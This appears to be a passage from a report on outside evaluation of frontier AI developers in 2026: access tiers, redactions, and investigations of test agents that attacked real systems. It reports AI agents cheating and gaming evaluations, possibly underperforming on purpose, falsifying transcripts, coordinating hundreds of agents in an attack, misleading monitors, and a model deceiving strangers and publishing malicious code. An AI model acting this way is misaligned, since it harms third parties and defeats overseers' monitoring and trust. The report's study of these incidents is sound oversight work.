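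A model may also misunderstand what a test is for. Forkast describes an Apollo test for deliberate underperformance in which a model tried to game the evaluation but, in about 70% of the samples in question, was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score just by assuming the model was trying to look good.

It may become harder to tell from transcripts whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over it. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. If a later model mentions tests less often, an evaluator will have to work out whether it notices them less often or just writes about them less.

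METR sees the same problem with misbehaviour in general. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because it was open enough for people to catch, which suggests that they would also catch more worrying tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot check this in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

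## Restricted access, payment and publication terms

Only the developer can grant the deep access that METR says such checks would need. Developers also usually have a say in what evaluators may publish. Limits on access and publication have loosened since 2023, though unevenly.

When the team that became METR tested GPT-4 in 2023, it could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* quotes the team as saying that it would have needed to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version to judge the released model's risky capabilities reliably. In 2024, researchers argued more broadly that black-box access, in which an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, is insufficient for an audit.

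### What each level of access reveals

Suppose the agent in the haulage company example finds the outdated program on the web server, tries two attacks and reports that it can't get in. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent was unable to break in or held back on purpose.

An evaluator with access only to the public interface uses the model as a customer would. It can see the agent's commands and final report, so it can catch any harmful action that the product's safeguards let through, but it can't see what the agent would have done without those safeguards.

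With reduced safeguards, the agent can continue, and the evaluator sees how far it gets and whether it strays from the intended target. The evaluator still can't tell whether an agent that fails was unable or unwilling to succeed, because a low-effort attack may look the same as an incompetent one.

An agent's visible reasoning may show whether it is underperforming on purpose, since it might write that it knows a working attack but would rather not score too well. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had another AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its choices, and what it writes can mislead, as Mythos 5's account of a simulated internet misled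 Anthropic's monitor.

Fine-tuning lets the evaluator check without relying on what the model writes. If a model always fails but nearly always succeeds after a little training on similar tasks, it probably had most of the ability already. Researchers who can inspect the model's internal activity can also look for signs that it recognised the test. Neither method shows how the model acquired the tendency, or whether it has behaved the same way elsewhere.

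An evaluator needs internal documents and answers from the developer to judge whether its measurements are misleading. These might show that training had rewarded the model for giving up early, or that the developer's own testers had seen the same behavior a month before. In the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But the developer writes the answers and chooses the documents. An evaluator can check whether the developer's argument is consistent, but may never learn about a file the developer didn't mention.

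Employee-level access lets evaluators search for relevant files themselves and question the people who wrote them. They can also look at how agents behave in the developer's daily work, not just in tests designed to look for particular behavior. They still can't find what nobody recorded, and some records usually remain closed to them.

An evaluator can have one kind of access without another. For example, someone who reviews internal documents may never run the model, and a security firm with access to an unfiltered model may know nothing about how it was trained.

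### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them, mainly examining the company's argument and evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

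METR's next review was more critical. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic cited a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, but objections like these depend more on careful reading than on access to such material.

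Access mattered more when METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research later in the year. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the research's speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

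METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training and computing power, looked at test results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain too.

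Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card. METR estimated 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models, which had not been released to the public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models had finished training between July and October.

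The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, given that METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models were more useful for ruling out another explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider would have struggled to establish this.

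This doesn't prove that Anthropic understated the acceleration in August, because METR's figure is for October and measures something different. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period. If the pace doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and the effects of different causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so AI's full effect could be larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, but the range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the question.

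METR's November report is about the speed of research, and METR did not search for missed attacks to produce it. METR was investigating the hacking incidents separately. The report shows that internal data can change what an evaluator can conclude about a company, but it is not evidence that the same data would have exposed an agent breaking into a website.

### What Anthropic removed

The broader a developer's right to redact a report, the closer it comes to a veto, which would let the developer stop the report altogether. If the haulage company test ended with an attack on a real business, removing the business's name would do readers little harm, but removing every command the agent typed would leave them unable to check the accusation.

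Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a German translation of the report's summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing, as is the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress. METR's conclusion that it saw no significant bottlenecks remains.

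METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers still can't judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

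Redactions don't always matter this much. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato wrote in a comment about the evaluation that none of this affected the conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

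This argument is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the information secret, and it decided for itself what to remove. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second reviewer with no stake in the company, who could then say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion.

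### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have editorial independence. But in private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

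Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval rights over the full text.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to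 share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. The table compares the tiers with the terms of METR's November report and of Apollo Research's later agreement with OpenAI.

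| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |
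| METR's November report | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule on staff conversations |

McCandlish said the work behind the November report was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. The report's heavy redactions therefore don't show how the October terms will work in practice.

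According to press accounts, the October agreement allows redaction of customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic's main reason for the November redactions was that the evidence might help competitors go faster, which doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If the list is complete and Anthropic reads it strictly, METR could publish much more next time. But the accounts only outline the categories, and a broad reading of "architecture" could cover a lot.

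Withholding customer data from evaluators protects people who never agreed to let outsiders read their conversations, but it also denies evaluators the best record of how the model behaves after release. METR's team can study agents in tests, in training and in Anthropic's own work, but it may have to rely on the company's summaries when a customer's agent does something it wasn't authorized to do.

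Team size may also limit how much evaluators can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners because large banks are examined by whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

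The numbers support him on transcripts. If each of the six read 50 transcripts every working day, they would read about 75,000 in a year, whereas Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents covered 481 million. The evaluators will have to use automated searches, probably with Anthropic's own tools and models, so they may miss whatever those tools and models miss. But access to staff and systems is still useful. An engineer might tell them, for example, that a monitor has been switched off, which would take longer to discover from transcripts.

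### What OpenAI has matched

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, depending on what each evaluation needs.

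Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Access based on need works best when the evaluator already knows what it needs. A team that can browse freely might find a problem in a system nobody had thought to include. But access for a specific question can go very deep. OpenAI's list includes source code, for example, whereas METR can't see Anthropic's model architecture.

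Under Apollo's agreement, which provides such access, a team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will examine, among other claims, whether training gave the models no incentive to do this. No evaluator could check that through the public interface, because two models can behave identically in a test after very different training.

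Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that nobody checked the monitoring alerts for a week and OpenAI won't attest to that, Apollo has to find independent proof, such as a log, or leave the claim out and say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

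The rule's purpose is sensible, since employees can be mistaken and a damaging claim should rest on more than one person's memory. But some failures leave no record, and staff may be the only people who know about them. Employees may also be less willing to speak if they know the company will be asked to confirm what they say. METR's proposal for private interviews addresses this reluctance but not the lack of records.

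Other developers have granted more limited access. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test internal models with visible reasoning and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

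### Why developers restrict access

Developers mainly fear that trade secrets will leak. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a competitor, by accident or after changing jobs. Developers also limit access to protect customers' privacy and to reduce the risk of theft, which could rise with each additional person who has access to an unreleased model. Technology companies commonly bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information, and Reuters has seen an evaluation contract that prohibits publishing such information without the developer's consent.

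Evaluators can make leaks less likely by limiting who knows sensitive information. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know the most sensitive facts about an unreleased model, such as its capabilities or even which company is developing it, and they refer to the model by a codename. These precautions don't help when the secret is itself evidence of a risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is commercially valuable and why it has started to deceive its monitors.

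Some of the protections under discussion in October would have drawbacks. Having company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked would make it harder for staff to speak candidly. Barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder to notice a problem shared by several developers, as in the Irregular cases.

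### Payment and dependence

A commercial firm like Irregular could lose a customer over an unwelcome report. METR avoids this conflict and says it discloses any others it can't mitigate. But it still relies on developers for access to new models, and an evaluator that loses that access can't do much of its work.

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. The best evidence for this is a statement by METR and Redwood Research, which examined the attack on Hugging Face. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

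That admission shows that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to keep a developer willing to cooperate, though it doesn't show that the report was wrong. The concern is also partly public-spirited, because people would know less if a harsh report led every developer to refuse access. This reasoning can soften a report even if no developer threatens anyone.

Government funding doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, and the institute had no way to insist. It did get early access to OpenAI's Astra. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that British officials feared that being denied access could become a pattern. Some suspected that the US government had asked for the restriction, but nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment. UK AISI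 had reported the attacks by Mythos 5 a month earlier, but the article does not link the decision to that report.

A House of Commons committee has identified the same weakness, having heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that UK AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. As long as developers choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement, even generous terms are not guaranteed to last.

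### Would more access have prevented the 2026 incidents?

Employee-level access would probably not have prevented the attacks in third-party tests. Irregular already had the access it needed to check its own environments, and UK AISI could have written a rule on internet use without more documents from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Both evaluators also had the models in the form they needed. The developers may have been the ones who lacked access, because it is unclear whether Anthropic could see Irregular's network logs.

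Payment doesn't explain the failure either, since the commercial supplier and the publicly funded institute both missed the start of the attacks.

If Anthropic had warned UK AISI that Mythos 5 might deceive strangers to complete a task, the institute might have closed the connection or watched it more closely. But Anthropic would have had to know this beforehand, and the behaviour came to light during UK AISI's test.

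Visible reasoning might also have made some attacks easier to find afterwards, but Anthropic's employees had access to it and didn't look at it for months. An embedded evaluator would have had the same records and might have been equally busy with other work.

An outsider is most likely to help by asking for records the developer hasn't thought to check. For example, Anthropic came across its January incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

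## How failures were reported and investigated

Anthropic searched its old tests for attacks because OpenAI had just disclosed one. It then told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told its other customers. No other developer is known to have found an attack at Irregular by searching its own records, so if either company had kept quiet, the others might have stayed unaware for much longer.

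### From the first notice to the last confirmation

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents in Irregular's tests |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to contact the three victims |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
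| About 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses its January incident and revises its July explanation |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after press enquiries |

Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular the following Monday. Over that weekend, Irregular's other customers could have kept testing in an environment open to the internet. Nobody could have known on the Friday whether the delay would do damage. It probably did little, since none of the published accounts mentions an attack during those days and Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's public disclosure.

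Irregular took two more days to tell OpenAI. Constantin reports that Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July, but does not give the dates for Meta and Google. UK AISI was slower to report. It stopped its runs on 28 July, and OpenAI heard about them six days later.

The victims had waited far longer, because nobody knew about the intrusions for months. During that time, a victim had no reason to change the passwords an agent had copied or to look for a remote-control script left on its machines. Anthropic had still not reached one of the first three organisations when it published, but by September it had notified everyone affected.

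Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's post. Until then, anyone comparing the developers would have thought that Google had avoided the problem. Gemini had got into some systems with credentials it found in public repositories, and other developers could have searched their own transcripts for the same behavior had they known.

Irregular said it had timed its August post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers out of respect for their respective processes". Google had not commented yet, although Irregular had told it in July. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular said the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which fits the dates better. The post also describes a model that strayed to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. Google later described a similar incident, so Irregular may have published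 part of Google's case a month before Google did, without naming the customer.

A week before that post, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Its spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but would not clarify whether "issues" meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. By its own later account, Irregular already knew about Google. Confidentiality may have prevented it from naming a client, but it could still have said that the public list was incomplete.

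Google did not announce its case, on the grounds that its safety checks had worked. That reasoning lets the company whose model broke in decide whether outsiders need to know. Even if Google was right about its own model, announcing the case would have helped people judge the supplier.

Anthropic published its findings only six days after identifying the incidents, and later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. Its account of which systems Claude had entered held up well, but its explanation of why Claude had attacked them did not. Anthropic could have published the facts just as quickly and left the explanation open.

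Its speed did help others. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own tests. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

### How an outside investigation works

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed completed example. It is useful here because the investigators described their methods and limits at length, although it is not a case of an evaluation partner missing something, since OpenAI was running the test itself.

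In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and that about 700 joined the attack.

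OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that he thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. The investigators could describe the week of the attack in great detail without being able to say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

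Two METR researchers and one Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could study the logs only there. They had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, so they returned in early August. They noted gaps in the data in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August to study a broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

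The team first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent with that name had usually assigned work to many others. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report might have misdescribed who was organising the agents.

Investigators also have to check whether the records are genuine. Some agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own incidents, but investigators can't assume its absence. Network logs or other records outside the agent's control can help confirm what it did.

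To review all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. The team had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed it. Anthropic's offline monitor had the same weakness with Mythos 5.

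Replays like Anthropic's can show how often a model would do the same thing again and what might have stopped it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR also wants developers to log such incidents systematically, and outsiders to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

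The last steps are redaction and publication. OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators included labeled paraphrases of some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

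METR and OpenAI both released their reports on 26 August, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking the company's claims was outside its scope, so readers can't treat METR's report as a check on OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

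Even with these limits, the investigation changed the explanation for the agents' attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have addressed much of the agents' apparent reason for attacking.

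### METR's investigation of the Claude incidents

By 9 September, METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. In July, Anthropic was also discussing letting METR sample from the relevant models so that METR could run its own replays.

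These terms are much broader than the six days and fixed date range at OpenAI. A wider date range matters because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. But as of December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal August report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's other publications on Anthropic, including its November report, are not part of this investigation.

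Almost all the detailed evidence about the Claude incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but said in July it couldn't release others without exposing the affected organisations. Outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation only for that run.

### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the agents did what their task asked and attacked real systems because the people running the test had made mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp, and that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

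Irregular says the incident with the shared company name shows nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was easy for most leading models to exploit. Its spokesperson also told Martin that the incidents had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin points out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went.

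Irregular's argument is stronger on capability than on behaviour, because breaking into a weak site is little evidence of a model's capability, but the decision to do so may still be informative about its behaviour. Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, and that those that left had no instructions to do so. The large share of runs that stayed inside isn't decisive, because an agent that quickly finds its intended target has no reason to look elsewhere.

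The best evidence against a purely operational explanation comes from Anthropic's September assessment. Besides replaying runs with altered evidence, its researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it answered that they might about 88% of the time. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Later, after the software condensed the model's earlier context for a second time, the share rose again to about 40%. The model's view of its surroundings seems to have depended heavily on what it had already done.

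The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases ordinarily, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted the acknowledgement in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

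A false statement in the prompt doesn't easily explain these results. Some caution is still warranted, because small changes in a question's wording changed the answers, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify those answers. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This difference suggests that the environment alone did not explain the behavior.

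But the attacks still needed the open connection, so whether the network or the model's behaviour matters more depends on the goal. An evaluator who wants to avoid another accident in a sealed test should fix the network first. The model's behaviour matters more for predicting what an agent will do for a customer, because customers often give agents internet access on purpose.

The replays suggest that missing instructions explain much of what Opus 4.7 did, whereas Mythos 5's behavior was due more to the model itself.

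Running the exercise from the beginning, in a safe replica with an accurate prompt, would distinguish between the two explanations better than replays that start partway through. If a model given clear limits from the start almost never left the exercise, the operational explanation would be much more plausible. If it still left often, the prompt could not be the main reason.

Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the behaviour. An outside investigator with access to the same training records could check whether Anthropic had overlooked tasks that rewarded ignoring inconvenient evidence.

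The reason for the improvement in newer models is also disputed. Anthropic tentatively credits updated training, but its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replica. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree on whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' better behaviour. Since more runs in a replica the models can recognise won't settle this, the researchers would need to vary how realistic the replica looks, or suppress the models' recognition of the test, and see whether the gap between old and new models remains.

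Other incidents at Anthropic make it harder to blame everything on one supplier's network. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August. Filling in a form is much less serious than breaking into a database, and these cases may have had quite different causes, but they show that Anthropic's agents were also reaching real organisations in other ways.

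American officials have largely rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. Jay Clayton, who heads a White House task force on AI, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible".

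### What regulators have demanded

In late summer, reporting such incidents to the US government was still voluntary, according to Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman arguing for federal legislation. He said he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies didn't have to report others like it.

The federal position hardened in October. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took its first action after learning of the visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report and remedy security incidents, and called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

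The consequences for a company that does not report incidents are less clear. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the original report did not specify any sanctions or how the government would monitor compliance. On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. Until a statute or regulation sets out who must report what, and by when, the October demand relies mostly on political pressure.

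The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A company that finds an old attack in its transcripts may be the only one that knows about it, as Anthropic was in July. It will be less willing to look for such attacks if every discovery leads to a penalty. But a broad exemption could protect a company that tested carelessly but reported promptly.

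The FTC is conducting a separate investigation, which a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. On 14 October the agency sent both OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it says people at other AI companies received similar demands. As of early November it had not announced any action against either developer or a date for the testimony.

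METR's inclusion could affect later investigations. METR holds evidence that developers shared voluntarily, and a developer may share less if it expects a regulator to ask for the same material. But an agency that can compel documents may be able to investigate parts of an incident that fall outside a negotiated scope.

The European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October to ask for details of the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, says formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

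The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales, but it exempts some research, which could matter a great deal for tests of unreleased models. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could avoid these exemptions by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during the companies' internal research. A developer could reply that pre-release testing is how it assesses risk, but that reply would be weaker if nobody had checked whether the test itself was safe.

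California's attorney general has used a more general law to sue OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other alleged cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026). Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and seeks money and a court order. The suit challenges how OpenAI tested its models, so a ruling could affect how developers supervise tests even if it doesn't address when they must report an accident.

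These measures deal mainly with developers. The AI Act duties that Newsit describes apply to companies that develop models, and the White House addressed its demand to AI companies. A testing firm such as Irregular doesn't clearly belong to either group. Yet it may be the first to know that an agent has left a test, and the only one that knows how many customers have the same problem. If only developers have to report, a regulator could receive four separate notices without learning that the same testing firm was involved in all four cases.

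## Repairs to test environments and to the evaluation system

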